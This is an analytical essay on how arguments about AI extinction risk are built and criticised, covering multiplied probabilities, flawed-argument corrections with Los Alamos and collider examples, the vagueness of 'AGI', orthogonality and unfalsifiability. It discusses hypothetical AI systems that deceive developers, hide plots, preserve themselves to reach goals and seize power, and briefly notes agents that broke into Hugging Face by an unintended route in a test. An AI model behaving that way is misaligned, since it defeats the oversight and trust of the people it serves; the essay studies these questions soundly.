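Critch and Tsimerman wrote these stories to answer people who hear warnings of extinction and ask "But how?" Such critics deserve an answer of this kind, and the stories support the possibility claim. They don't show that any of the events is probable, and the paper gives no probabilities. Humanity has to avoid all five kinds of event to survive, but this is true by definition, however unlikely the events are. If each kind of event had an independent 1% chance of happening, the total risk would be about 5%. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, it would be about 0.05%.

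### The multiple-stage fallacy

Steven Pinker distrusts long chains of premises. In a 2023 exchange with the writer Richard Hanania, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, one of his complaints was that people who fear AI add one dubious assumption after another. He said the whole deduction "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain of hypotheticals".

Pinker is right that a conclusion that needs six uncertain premises is less probable than any one of them. This is a good objection to someone who finds each premise plausible and infers that the conclusion is too. It is weaker against Carlsmith, who multiplied the probabilities and still got a 5% probability for the conclusion.

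Yudkowsky warns of the opposite mistake, the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which a person divides an event into so many stages that it looks much less likely than it is. jefftk (2016) quotes his explanation in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. People estimate a late stage without fully imagining that all the earlier ones have happened. They forget that an event may come about in more than one way. They also like to give moderate probabilities, so a list with enough stages can make anything look nearly impossible. Yudkowsky's example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who had listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination might fail. Yudkowsky suspected that when Silver estimated the later stages, he was still imagining the candidate he knew, rather than one who had been winning up to March.

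The number of stages in an argument can change a person's risk estimate even when they have learned nothing new. Someone who answers "about 50%" to every question gets a 1.6% risk from Carlsmith's six premises and 6.25% from the four survival stories. If asked directly whether AI will destroy humanity, they give 50%.

Yudkowsky had also criticised jefftk's estimate of how likely cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, was to work. jefftk replied that he had estimated each stage assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He defended the method by pointing out that businesses use it to predict how many people will complete every step of a purchase. Those predictions do well, but a shop can count how many visitors reach the checkout, and nobody has similar counts for Carlsmith's premises.

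Carlsmith tried to guard against the fallacy. He rewrote the argument with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also restated both versions as claims that things will turn out well, which gave a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. He admitted that this was a limited check because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He added that a short list of premises can hide how many assumptions an argument needs, and that some events do depend on many conditions.

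Claimants can make the reverse error. According to *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a long list of ways something could happen may mislead people just as a long list of requirements can. If a reader generously gives each of Critch and Tsimerman's five kinds of event a 10% chance, and the events are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 41%. Critics who lengthen the list of premises and claimants who lengthen the list of disasters both rely on people's reluctance to give very low or very high probabilities.

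### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a careful multiplication can have a flaw that its author hasn't noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report tells readers how probable a catastrophe is *if the report's argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. The probability that readers want is then:

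P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so you think there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, you put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million. Adding the report's one in a billion barely changes this, so your estimate should be about a thousand times higher than the report's.

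The same formula lowers a near-certain prediction of doom, as Ord and colleagues note. Suppose a claimant's argument implies a 99% chance of catastrophe, and you would put the chance at 5% if the argument turned out to be flawed. The results depend on how far you trust the argument:

| What the argument implies | Chance that it is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
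|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 99% | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| 99% | 50% | 5% | 52% |
| 99% | 90% | 5% | 14% |

An argument for near-certain doom needs about an even chance of being sound to make doom more likely than not. A much less reliable argument could still justify costly action. If the argument had a 90% chance of being flawed, the overall risk would be 14%, which is still above the 10% threshold for the ban when only its direct cost counts.

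A moderate estimate such as Carlsmith's changes much less, unless the reader thinks his argument is quite likely to be flawed and would give a very different probability without it.

Ord and colleagues support their figure of 1 in 1,000 with evidence of how often people make mistakes. By one estimate, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Small slips occur in work on AI too. Cappelen and colleagues describe a pessimist who gives each survival story a chance of between 5% and 25%, and they report a risk of destruction between roughly 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32%.

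An argument can be wrong because of an arithmetic error, a wrong theory, or a model that applies a correct theory but leaves something out. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it from within. Repeating his calculation wouldn't have exposed the mistake. Ord and colleagues recommend several independent arguments, because one can still hold if another fails.

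The formula doesn't imply that every activity is dangerous. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but Ord and colleagues reply that holding on to it seems just as likely to do so. Using the formula also requires a value for P(X given not-A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, and that value comes largely from a person's prior.

### Setting fire to the atmosphere

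In the 1940s, some of the physicists designing the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos wondered whether an explosion might start an unstoppable chain reaction in the air or the oceans. Rudner had this danger in mind when he asked how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* describes how the physicist Emil Konopinski and his colleagues studied whether nitrogen nuclei in the heated air could fuse and release enough energy to keep the reaction going. Their calculations indicated that the hot air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could supply it. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, and that it was less likely still to consume the whole atmosphere.

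"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) acknowledges the main objection to its own argument, a "distant probability" that a nuclear reaction could spread through the atmosphere in some more complicated way than its calculations assumed. It calls further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

The novelist Pearl Buck later reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, said he would have stopped the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. *A critical look* doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced this number. Konopinski and his colleagues had given a physical reason why the fire would go out, but turning that into a probability also required estimating the chance that they had overlooked something.

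Physicists really could have overlooked something. In 1954, physicists at Los Alamos predicted that a bomb test called Castle Bravo would release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15, because they had left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

### The collider reviews

Particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, raised similar fears. Some people worried that the collisions could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert the planet into more of itself.

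The physicists' main reply was that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, and these bodies still exist. In 1999, Arnon Dar and colleagues applied a version of this argument to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States. But a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass through matter harmlessly, while one made in a collider could be slow enough to do damage. Dar's group therefore considered strangelets that form in space, slow down in magnetic fields and end up inside new stars, where they might cause explosions. From the number of exploding stars, the group calculated that the chance of disaster was below 2 in a billion per year.

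Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. A 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a total chance of about 0.3%, far larger than the risk Dar and colleagues had calculated. In 2005 the physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the argument did not account for survivorship bias, and after correcting for it they put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The collider had already been running for five years on the basis of the flawed argument, though the corrected estimate was even more reassuring.

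The dispute over the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was mainly about black holes. A 2003 safety review relied on the theory that tiny black holes evaporate almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation. But other physicists had suggested using black holes made in colliders to test that theory, and critics reasonably asked why a safety review should take it for granted.

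In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano responded with an argument in three layers. They first argued that several theories predict that black holes evaporate rapidly. If these theories were all wrong, a black hole made by a cosmic ray should still keep its electric charge, which would stop it inside the Earth or another body. The survival of these bodies would then be evidence that such black holes are harmless. If that reasoning also failed, a stable, uncharged black hole would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or already have destroyed dense stars, such as white dwarfs, that astronomers can still see.

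CERN's safety group used this work in its own report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), which concluded that the survival of stars and planets shows such collisions "cannot be dangerous". *The Black Hole Case* (2009) objects to how CERN reached this conclusion. Giddings and Mangano gave their paper to the safety group before they showed it to other scientists or the public. A CERN committee then described the group's report as "proof" of safety, a stronger claim than the two physicists had made. Mangano was also one of the report's five authors, so the report wasn't a fully independent check on his work.

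Mangano later spoke of a probability of disaster below 1 in 10^40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human argument is that reliable. Ord and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that the world would accept the collider if it caused no more than 1,000 expected deaths. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15% to meet that limit. They thought CERN needed a further argument before it could assume so low a figure. A physicist could answer that a flaw in the safety argument doesn't make the collider itself dangerous, and that disaster would still require several unlikely things to be true at once. That is a reasonable argument that disaster would be unlikely even if the safety argument were flawed, but CERN's defenders would have to make it.

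### What AI lacks by comparison

In both cases, physicists and their critics largely agreed about what a disaster would require. The air would have to gain energy faster than it lost it, or a black hole would have to form, stop inside the Earth and grow. Critics could question a particular step, such as evaporation, and physicists could check it or add an argument that didn't depend on it.

People who argue about AI have no agreed model of this kind. Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment is his own judgement, and no accepted theory would let someone else calculate a better figure. Thorstad disputes the theorems that were meant to show why an AI system would seek power. There is also no evidence comparable to the cosmic rays, because nobody can observe billions of planets where superintelligent machines have already been running.

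This makes it hard for either side to meet a burden of proof by calculation. Suppose a developer argues that the risk of catastrophe is one in a million, and an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed. If the outsider would put the risk at 5% without the argument, the overall risk is about 1.5%, well above the 0.1% threshold for funding research. If they would put it at 0.1%, the overall risk is about 0.03%, which is below the threshold. The developer's figure of one in a million makes almost no difference to either result.

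## How vague terms and contested assumptions enlarge a claim

Multiplying the probabilities of several premises works only if every word keeps the same meaning throughout. Suppose someone is 90% sure that companies will build a program that can do most office work, and thinks any such program has a 10% chance of being able to take control of a country. She should then be 9% sure that companies will build a program that can take control of a country. But if she calls both abilities "artificial general intelligence", she may end up 90% sure that they will build one.

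Claims about AI often grow in this way, in four steps:

1. People agree on the core meaning of a term.
2. Someone stretches the term to cover disputed cases.
3. They attach a contested assumption to the stretched meaning.
4. They ask critics to refute the whole package.

A critic who only disputes the assumption then seems to deny the core meaning as well, which nearly everyone accepts.

### From "many tasks" to "every task"

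The word "general" in "general intelligence" began as the opposite of "specialised". Klee points out in *Definitions have consequences* that it can mean being intelligent about many things or about everything. As a result, he says, people use "AGI" both for "a computer program that can do a lot of different things" and for "an artificial, sentient being with godlike capabilities".

Suppose someone says that ChatGPT does so much with text that we'll soon see the first real AGI. A listener who takes "AGI" to mean a program with many uses will agree. The speaker then argues that people rule the world because they have more general intelligence than chimpanzees, so an AI with more general intelligence than people will rule it instead. "AGI" now means something that can do everything, including take control, and a listener who objects seems to be denying that AI will keep improving.

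Klee doubts the comparison with chimpanzees. He says a chimpanzee left alone in the jungle would do fine, while the person making the argument wouldn't survive the night, so there may be other reasons why people are in charge. A claimant can answer that people gained power by pooling their knowledge, which AI systems could also do. That is a reasonable argument, but the claimant has to make it separately, because the word "general" doesn't imply it.

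Klee's remedy comes from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought that fully understanding a definition means understanding its consequences. Klee would ask the speaker whether they expect software that can both write a symphony and design a drug better than any human. Klee thinks such software is unlikely soon.

Klee's own second definition also enlarges the claim by including sentience, which the usual argument for catastrophe doesn't require. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and he leaves open whether it would be conscious. Showing that sentient, godlike machines are improbable therefore doesn't answer his argument.

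### Motte-and-bailey

Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, named a related tactic after the medieval motte-and-bailey castle. The motte was a stone tower on a mound, dark and damp but easy to defend. The bailey was the desirable land around it, protected only by a ditch or similar barrier. The inhabitants retreated to the motte when attackers pressed hard and returned to the bailey when they gave up. In an argument, the bailey is the bold claim someone wants to make, and the motte is the modest claim they defend when challenged.

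Shackel was criticising postmodernist philosophers such as Michel Foucault. Foucault wrote that "truth is already power" but also defined truth as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. When Shackel replaced "truth" with this definition in Foucault's text, the startling claims about truth became ordinary remarks about social institutions.

The blogger Scott Alexander helped to popularise the idea, as he recalls in Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), and some people began to call it a fallacy. Shackel replied on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics that a motte-and-bailey is a body of claims, or doctrine, and that the fallacy is to offer arguments for the motte as if they supported the bailey. The distinction matters when different people defend different parts of a doctrine. If a cautious academic defends the possibility claim and a campaigner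 asserts the likely-doom claim, neither has necessarily argued badly. But Shackel thinks critics can still object when both profess the same doctrine and one shields the other from criticism. People who make claims about AI risk often don't share a doctrine, so Carlsmith, who first put the risk at about 5%, doesn't have to defend Soares's figure of 90%.

The orthogonality thesis shows how the slide can happen. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* complains that people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the best ways to do good, use the thesis for three different claims:

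- It is theoretically possible to combine high intelligence with almost any motivation.
- There is a substantial chance that advanced AI will be unfriendly.
- Intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated, so advanced AI is almost certain to be incompatible with humans.

These roughly match the possibility, serious-risk and likely-doom claims. The post's author argues that the two best-known papers on the thesis, by Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong, support only the claim about what is possible, although some of their wording suggests more. The thesis's name adds to the confusion, since many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In a small poll by the post's author, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. But in a poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and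 the wording clearly affected the answers, so the polls are only weak evidence of how common the confusion is.

Some claimants argue for the bailey directly. In a comment that the post quotes, Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asks why we should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space of possible goals without a specific reason to think we will. The answer depends largely on how developers choose the goals, since a person aiming a dart may hit a bullseye that a random throw would almost certainly miss. Nearly all developers want an AI that is compatible with humans, and the post suggests that building one might be about as easy as building any other kind. To show that catastrophe is likely, a claimant has to argue that developers are likely to fail at this, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't address.

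### General reasons and specific programmes

A general argument for concern might be that AI will probably transform the world this century, so people should try to influence how it develops. A specific argument might be that AI trained by current methods will deceive its developers and seize power, so donors should fund research into detecting deception. The general argument is more likely to be right because it assumes less, but it gives less guidance about what to do, since it supports work on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance as well as it supports research into deception. Someone who persuades a donor with the general argument still has to explain why research into deception deserves the money.

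A critic who refutes one detailed story about an AI takeover may defeat the case for detecting deception, but not the general argument.

In politics, a simple statement can become a step towards a much larger programme. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*, a post by someone who thinks humanity is in peril, discusses the 2025 Superintelligence Statement. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The policy writer Dean W. Ball objected that this was a prelude to giving global institutions a monopoly over the technology. He said that no consensus existed for such a monopoly, and that creating "a false appearance of consensus" was counterproductive.

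The post describes this worry as reasonable. It also discusses "hedge drift", in which an author states a claim with careful caveats and other people repeat it without them. An author who expects this can let others spread the bold version while defending only the modest one. One suggested remedy is to state the larger policy openly. According to the post, Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has mostly done so, for example by saying that governments should be willing to go to war over illegal data centres, a policy that critics may find appalling.

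Ball's objection also carries a burden of proof. A person can sign the statement and still oppose a global monopoly, so Ball needs some reason to think that accepting the prohibition would make such a monopoly more likely.

### How borderline cases move a boundary

Ball was making a slippery slope argument, which claims that if people accept one proposal, they will later accept something worse. Textbooks usually call this a fallacy, but Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, found that people think some of these arguments are stronger than others. Sixty psychology students rated arguments on subjects such as identity cards and voluntary euthanasia, and were more convinced when the argument described a probable way for the bad outcome to happen and when the outcome was worse.

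The researchers suggested that slopes can be slippery because of how people classify things. Most everyday categories have no sharp boundary, so people compare a new case with cases already classified. If a vet considers a 10 kg dog underweight, an owner will probably think the same of a similar dog weighing 10.5 kg. Accepting a case near the boundary moves the boundary outwards, which makes the next case easier to accept.

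To test this, the researchers told another 60 students that land in Finland qualified for protection if it had an unusually high number of large animal species. An area with 149 species had not qualified. Some students learned that an area with 194 species had qualified, and others that an area with 218 had. The students then considered an area with 179 species, which is closer to 194 than to 149, but closer to 149 than to 218. The researchers therefore expected the students who heard about the area with 194 species to be more willing to protect the new area and to find a matching slippery slope argument stronger. *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) reports later experiments in which slippery slope arguments did become stronger when people put similar items in the same category.

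"AGI" has no sharp boundary either, though nobody in these experiments classified AI systems. If people agree to use the term for a chatbot that writes good code, they will probably use it for a slightly better chatbot, and eventually for everything from today's products to a machine that could seize power. People may then fear today's products because of what the machine could do, or trust the machine because today's products seem harmless. Either would be a mistake, because renaming something doesn't change what it can do. Shackel makes this point with an old riddle, whose answer is that a dog has four legs even if you call its tail a leg.

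### What "goal-directed" means

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that the usual case for catastrophe may use "goal-directed" in more than one sense. Claimants expect companies to build goal-directed systems because such systems are useful, and they also say that goal-directed systems will try to control the world's resources. But the systems that companies find useful may not be the ones that would try to control resources.

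The systems that seek control are utility maximisers, which always do whatever they believe best satisfies a fixed set of preferences. Almost any resource could help satisfy many sets of preferences, so a utility maximiser has a reason to acquire nearly everything. But a system can tend to bring about a result without seizing every opportunity. A thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees, and a more capable one might also open and close the windows. Only a system much closer to a utility maximiser would influence your culture and build a mining empire to control the room's temperature. Companies may not want systems that go that far, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways.

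Claimants also argue that a system with inconsistent preferences has a reason to correct them and so become more like a utility maximiser (a "coherence argument"). Grace thinks this is broadly right, but shows how a correction could fail. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its preferences about oranges and pears conflict, so it lowers the value it places on oranges to match that of pears. It now prefers apples to bananas, bananas to oranges and pears, and pears to apples, which is just as inconsistent.

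Grace presents these objections as gaps that someone may be able to fill, and events since 2022 count against part of her account. In one safer future she sketches, most customers want systems like GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without pursuing a result. Companies now build agents that pursue a result for hours. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also found a route nobody had intended, which the weakest systems in Grace's account wouldn't look for. But their behaviour in one test doesn't show that they want to control everything. None of this undermines Grace's most important point, that disaster requires a certain degree of goal-directedness and nobody knows how much or how quickly systems will reach it.

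### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021) make a similar charge about "intelligence" in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reduce the standard argument for existential risk from AI to the orthogonality thesis and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They accept both claims, but think each is true of a different kind of intelligence.

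Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. General intelligence, as they describe it, also includes the ability to step back and ask which goals matter. They compare a foot soldier, who finds clever ways to carry out orders, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. An AI would need general intelligence to escape human control. But a system that can reconsider its goals might give up a harmful one, so the claim that an AI could have any goal may hold only for instrumental intelligence.

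Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary AI that plays the board game Go. Those making the claim suppose the AI could realise that robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or killing all humans, would help it win. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would have to use that goal to judge whether to switch to preserving ecosystems. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so the machine would keep its goal. The Go player could likewise understand, without caring, that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments or increase suffering.

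Häggström concedes that his reply would fail if three conditions all held: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He is sceptical that they do, but admits that his defence of fixed goals is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligent machine can have such goals. Since nobody can be certain that the conditions are false, he treats them as lowering the risk, but concludes that it is "still nonzero", so the argument's conclusion holds.

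If "intelligence" means the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, both premises can be true in the same sense of the word, which answers the charge of equivocation. But saying that the risk is nonzero only means that a catastrophe is possible. Häggström recognizes that this could be misunderstood and adds that he doesn't mean a tiny risk. At the time, he estimated the risk at around 10% over the next hundred years, but he supports that estimate in a separate book.

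Müller and Cannon also limit their claim. They think purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly. They admit they may be wrong about existential risk, and say it is worth investigating because so much is at stake.

### The charge that AGI is an illusion

A broader attack rejects the idea of AGI altogether. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AGI "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". A 2024 version by Milton Mueller, an internet governance scholar, blames three fallacies, listed in the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024). The first is the idea that a machine can have a general intelligence like ours. The second is anthropomorphism, or crediting machines with human-like goals, desires and a wish to survive. The third concerns the power that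 superior calculating ability would bring.

The charge of anthropomorphism is only partly fair. Under the instrumental convergence thesis, a machine would preserve itself in order to achieve its other goals, so claimants don't have to assume that it fears death. In an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. But this depends on the robot pursuing its goal persistently enough, which Grace questions. The charge about power is harder to dismiss. Even if a machine thinks much better than we do, a claimant has to explain how it would overcome people who control factories, power stations and armies.

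People who promise great benefits from AI also gain from vague terms. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, observes that AGI has attracted unprecedented investment and political attention despite lacking a clear definition. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of AGI is "tilting the scales" in debates about how AI affects society. A company that asks for lenient laws because AGI will cure diseases attaches a contested assumption to the term, as does someone who claims that AGI will seize power, and both need to support their assumptions with evidence.

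### The supersized machine

The best defence of vague terms is that a word can be unclear in borderline cases but clear in extreme ones. Steven Pinker complains that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that runs from animals through humans to superintelligence. Alexander uses this defence against that complaint in his letter to Pinker.

"On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines", a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, argues that machines can never become larger than humans because size isn't a single quantity. In Alexander's retelling, a snake can be many feet long but only a few inches tall, and a bubble may have a large surface and almost nothing in it. A black hole can be supermassive and also an infinitely small point. By this reasoning, it would be naive to call any machine "bigger" than a person, even though a cruise ship obviously is.

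He also cites evidence that "general intelligence" describes something real in AI. According to a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in AI models' scores on tests ranging from grammar and trivia to programming, so models that do better on one kind of test tend to do better on the others.

Comparing intelligence to physical size is a good answer to anyone who thinks that comparing the intelligence of humans and machines is meaningless. A cruise ship exceeds a person in length, height, volume and weight, so it is bigger however we combine these measurements. A machine that beat people at every mental task would be more intelligent in the same way. Today's systems are more like a snake that is longer than a person but weighs less, because they are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Alexander accepts this, but expects that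 if they keep improving, they will eventually surpass us even at what they do worst.

The defence works for the second of the four steps, where someone stretches a term, but not for the third, where they attach an assumption to it. We can't infer what a machine would try to do from its intelligence, any more than we can infer a cruise ship's destination from its size.

### Critics who redefine intelligence

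Critics can change the meaning of "intelligence" too. Chess was once a standard example of a game that requires it. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, many people said the computer was only calculating. Alexander recalls that in 2023 Pinker pointed to AI systems that couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. If such a failure is evidence that machines lack intelligence, a later success should count as evidence that they are gaining it. A critic who picks a new example each time machines master the old one may end up defining intelligence as whatever machines can't do yet, so that no machine could count as intelligent, however dangerous it became.

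Changing a definition can be fair. Chess may have been a poor test of intelligence, because a program can win by searching through far more moves than any human could. But a critic who drops a test should explain what was wrong with it and say in advance what result would change their mind.

A dispute in early 2026 shows why the definition of AGI matters. A commentary in *Nature* argued that AGI had arrived because large language models have enough breadth and depth by the standard we apply to humans. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objected that this is true only "if we squint". He traced the claim to functionalism, a theory that identifies minds by what they do.

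If Salvaggio is right that language models don't think, they may lack intelligence in the sense that requires thought, but they could still be dangerous, because the danger depends on what they can do. A critic who infers that they can't be dangerous makes the same kind of mistake that Müller and Cannon found in the claimants' argument. If instead the *Nature* commentary is right that AGI has already arrived, it did so without taking control of anything, so a claimant who says that AGI could take over must mean something more capable than the systems the commentary describes.

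### Replacing the term with its definition

Shackel's method of replacing a word with its definition can test any of these arguments. Suppose a claimant says that companies will build AGI within ten years and that AGI could take control from humanity, so within ten years companies will build something that could take control. Both premises have to be true under the same definition of AGI.

| Definition of "AGI" | Companies will build it within ten years | It could take control from humanity |
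|---|---|---|
| A program that can do many different tasks | True, since such programs already exist | Doesn't follow from the definition |
| A program that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks | Plausible, and some say it already exists | Disputed, and depends on its goals, its access and human defences |
| A program that outdoes people at everything, including gaining power | Disputed | Close to true by definition |

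No definition of AGI makes it obvious both that someone will build it within ten years and that it could overpower us. Under the weakest definition, the claimant has to show that a program with many uses could overpower us. Under the strongest, the hard part is showing that anyone will build AGI that soon. A critic can accept one premise under a given definition and reject the other without contradicting herself, and she doesn't have to prove that AGI is impossible in every sense.

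The same test applies to a critic who argues that AI can't take control from humanity because AI systems aren't intelligent and only something intelligent could take control. If "intelligent" means having conscious thoughts, the first premise may be true, but the critic has to explain why taking control requires consciousness. If it means being good at achieving goals, the second premise is plausible, but some systems are already good at achieving goals in some areas, and the critic has to argue that AI won't become good at it in the areas that matter for taking control.

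## How missing evidence is counted

Once people agree on what a claim means, they can ask what they should have seen by now if it were true. This was easy to answer for the railway timetable, which should list every stop. Claimants and critics disagree about what signs would come before an AI catastrophe, so they also disagree about what to conclude from not having seen any.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

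A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the best-known case for AI doom, made in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is not falsifiable. By their summary, the book predicts that AI systems trained by anything like today's methods will have preferences very different from ours, and that once these systems are more powerful than we are, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

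Barnett and colleagues want the prediction that a superintelligence would be unfriendly to follow from a theory supported by evidence. They say it would be unreasonable to demand to see such a superintelligence first. But a theory about how training shapes motives should have implications for the systems that companies have already trained. If it has implications only for future superintelligent machines, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable".

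Barnett and colleagues also say that if AI systems were inclined to plot against people, they would expect users to have noticed by now. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch a system plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little, because its developers trained it until it talked that way. Barnett and colleagues object that this reasoning would cast suspicion on anybody. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but the idea is implausible without specific evidence of a plot. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models, or how easily developers would make such capable systems friendly, yet have always maintained that their theory was compatible with the new evidence.

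An analogy can also support a theory. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection, which gave humans a taste for ice cream that nobody could have predicted. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only an animal's genes, while training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison, since someone raised where everybody thinks lending money at interest is immoral will probably think so too. Neither comparison is a test of AI systems, so the dispute still depends on how those systems behave.

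Marc Andreessen had made a shorter version of the charge in the 2023 essay published by Andreessen Horowitz. He asked what would falsify the hypothesis of catastrophe and how we would know "when we are getting into a danger zone". The second question is more useful, because answering it would mean naming a sign that comes before the disaster. He then called the claimants' position a conspiracy theory and questioned their motives.

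Claimants could also question Andreessen's motives, since he invests in technology companies. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they write that critics expect its work to destroy the world. All four could lose money if governments acted on the warnings. Their financial interest is a reason to check their factual claims carefully, but it doesn't affect whether a theory needs testable consequences.

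### The arithmetic of absence

Suppose a warning sign has a 60% chance of having appeared by now if the danger is real, and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the sign has appeared, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.2, so the odds of danger triple. The chance that it hasn't appeared is 40% if the danger is real and 80% if it isn't, so its absence gives a ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.8 and halves the odds.

The table shows what happens to someone who starts with a 20% probability of danger, for this sign and three others:

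| Chance of the sign if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Probability of danger if the sign appears | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 43% | 11% |
| 95% | 5% | 83% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 1% | 56% | 19% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The absence of a warning sign is very reassuring if the sign would have a 95% chance of appearing when the danger is real. If that chance is only 5%, the sign is like a slip by a spy who rarely makes mistakes. Catching the slip would be alarming, but a day without one is hardly any comfort.

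If seeing a warning sign would raise our estimate of the danger, not seeing it must lower that estimate, at least slightly. So if a theory implies that a dangerous system would look just as safe as a harmless one, neither good nor bad behaviour is evidence for or against the theory. If dangerous systems would look even safer than harmless ones because they take care to hide, an occasional lapse should make us slightly less worried.

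Many failures to find evidence can add up, even when each one is only weak evidence. If fifty independent tests all failed to find the spy's slip, the probability would fall from 20% to about 3%. But a million conversations with the same chatbot are not independent tests. If a system would behave well in every conversation where it had nothing to gain by behaving badly, more friendly answers in such conversations would add no evidence beyond the first.

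### Good and bad behaviour in today's systems

Yudkowsky and Soares have a point about friendly chatbots. An applicant who knows that a company hires only polite people will be polite at the interview, whatever he is like at home, so his politeness has a likelihood ratio close to one. The colleague with the cookies hasn't been selected that way. We also know from long experience that very few colleagues are poisoners, but nobody has similar experience with AI systems that could get away with serious harm.

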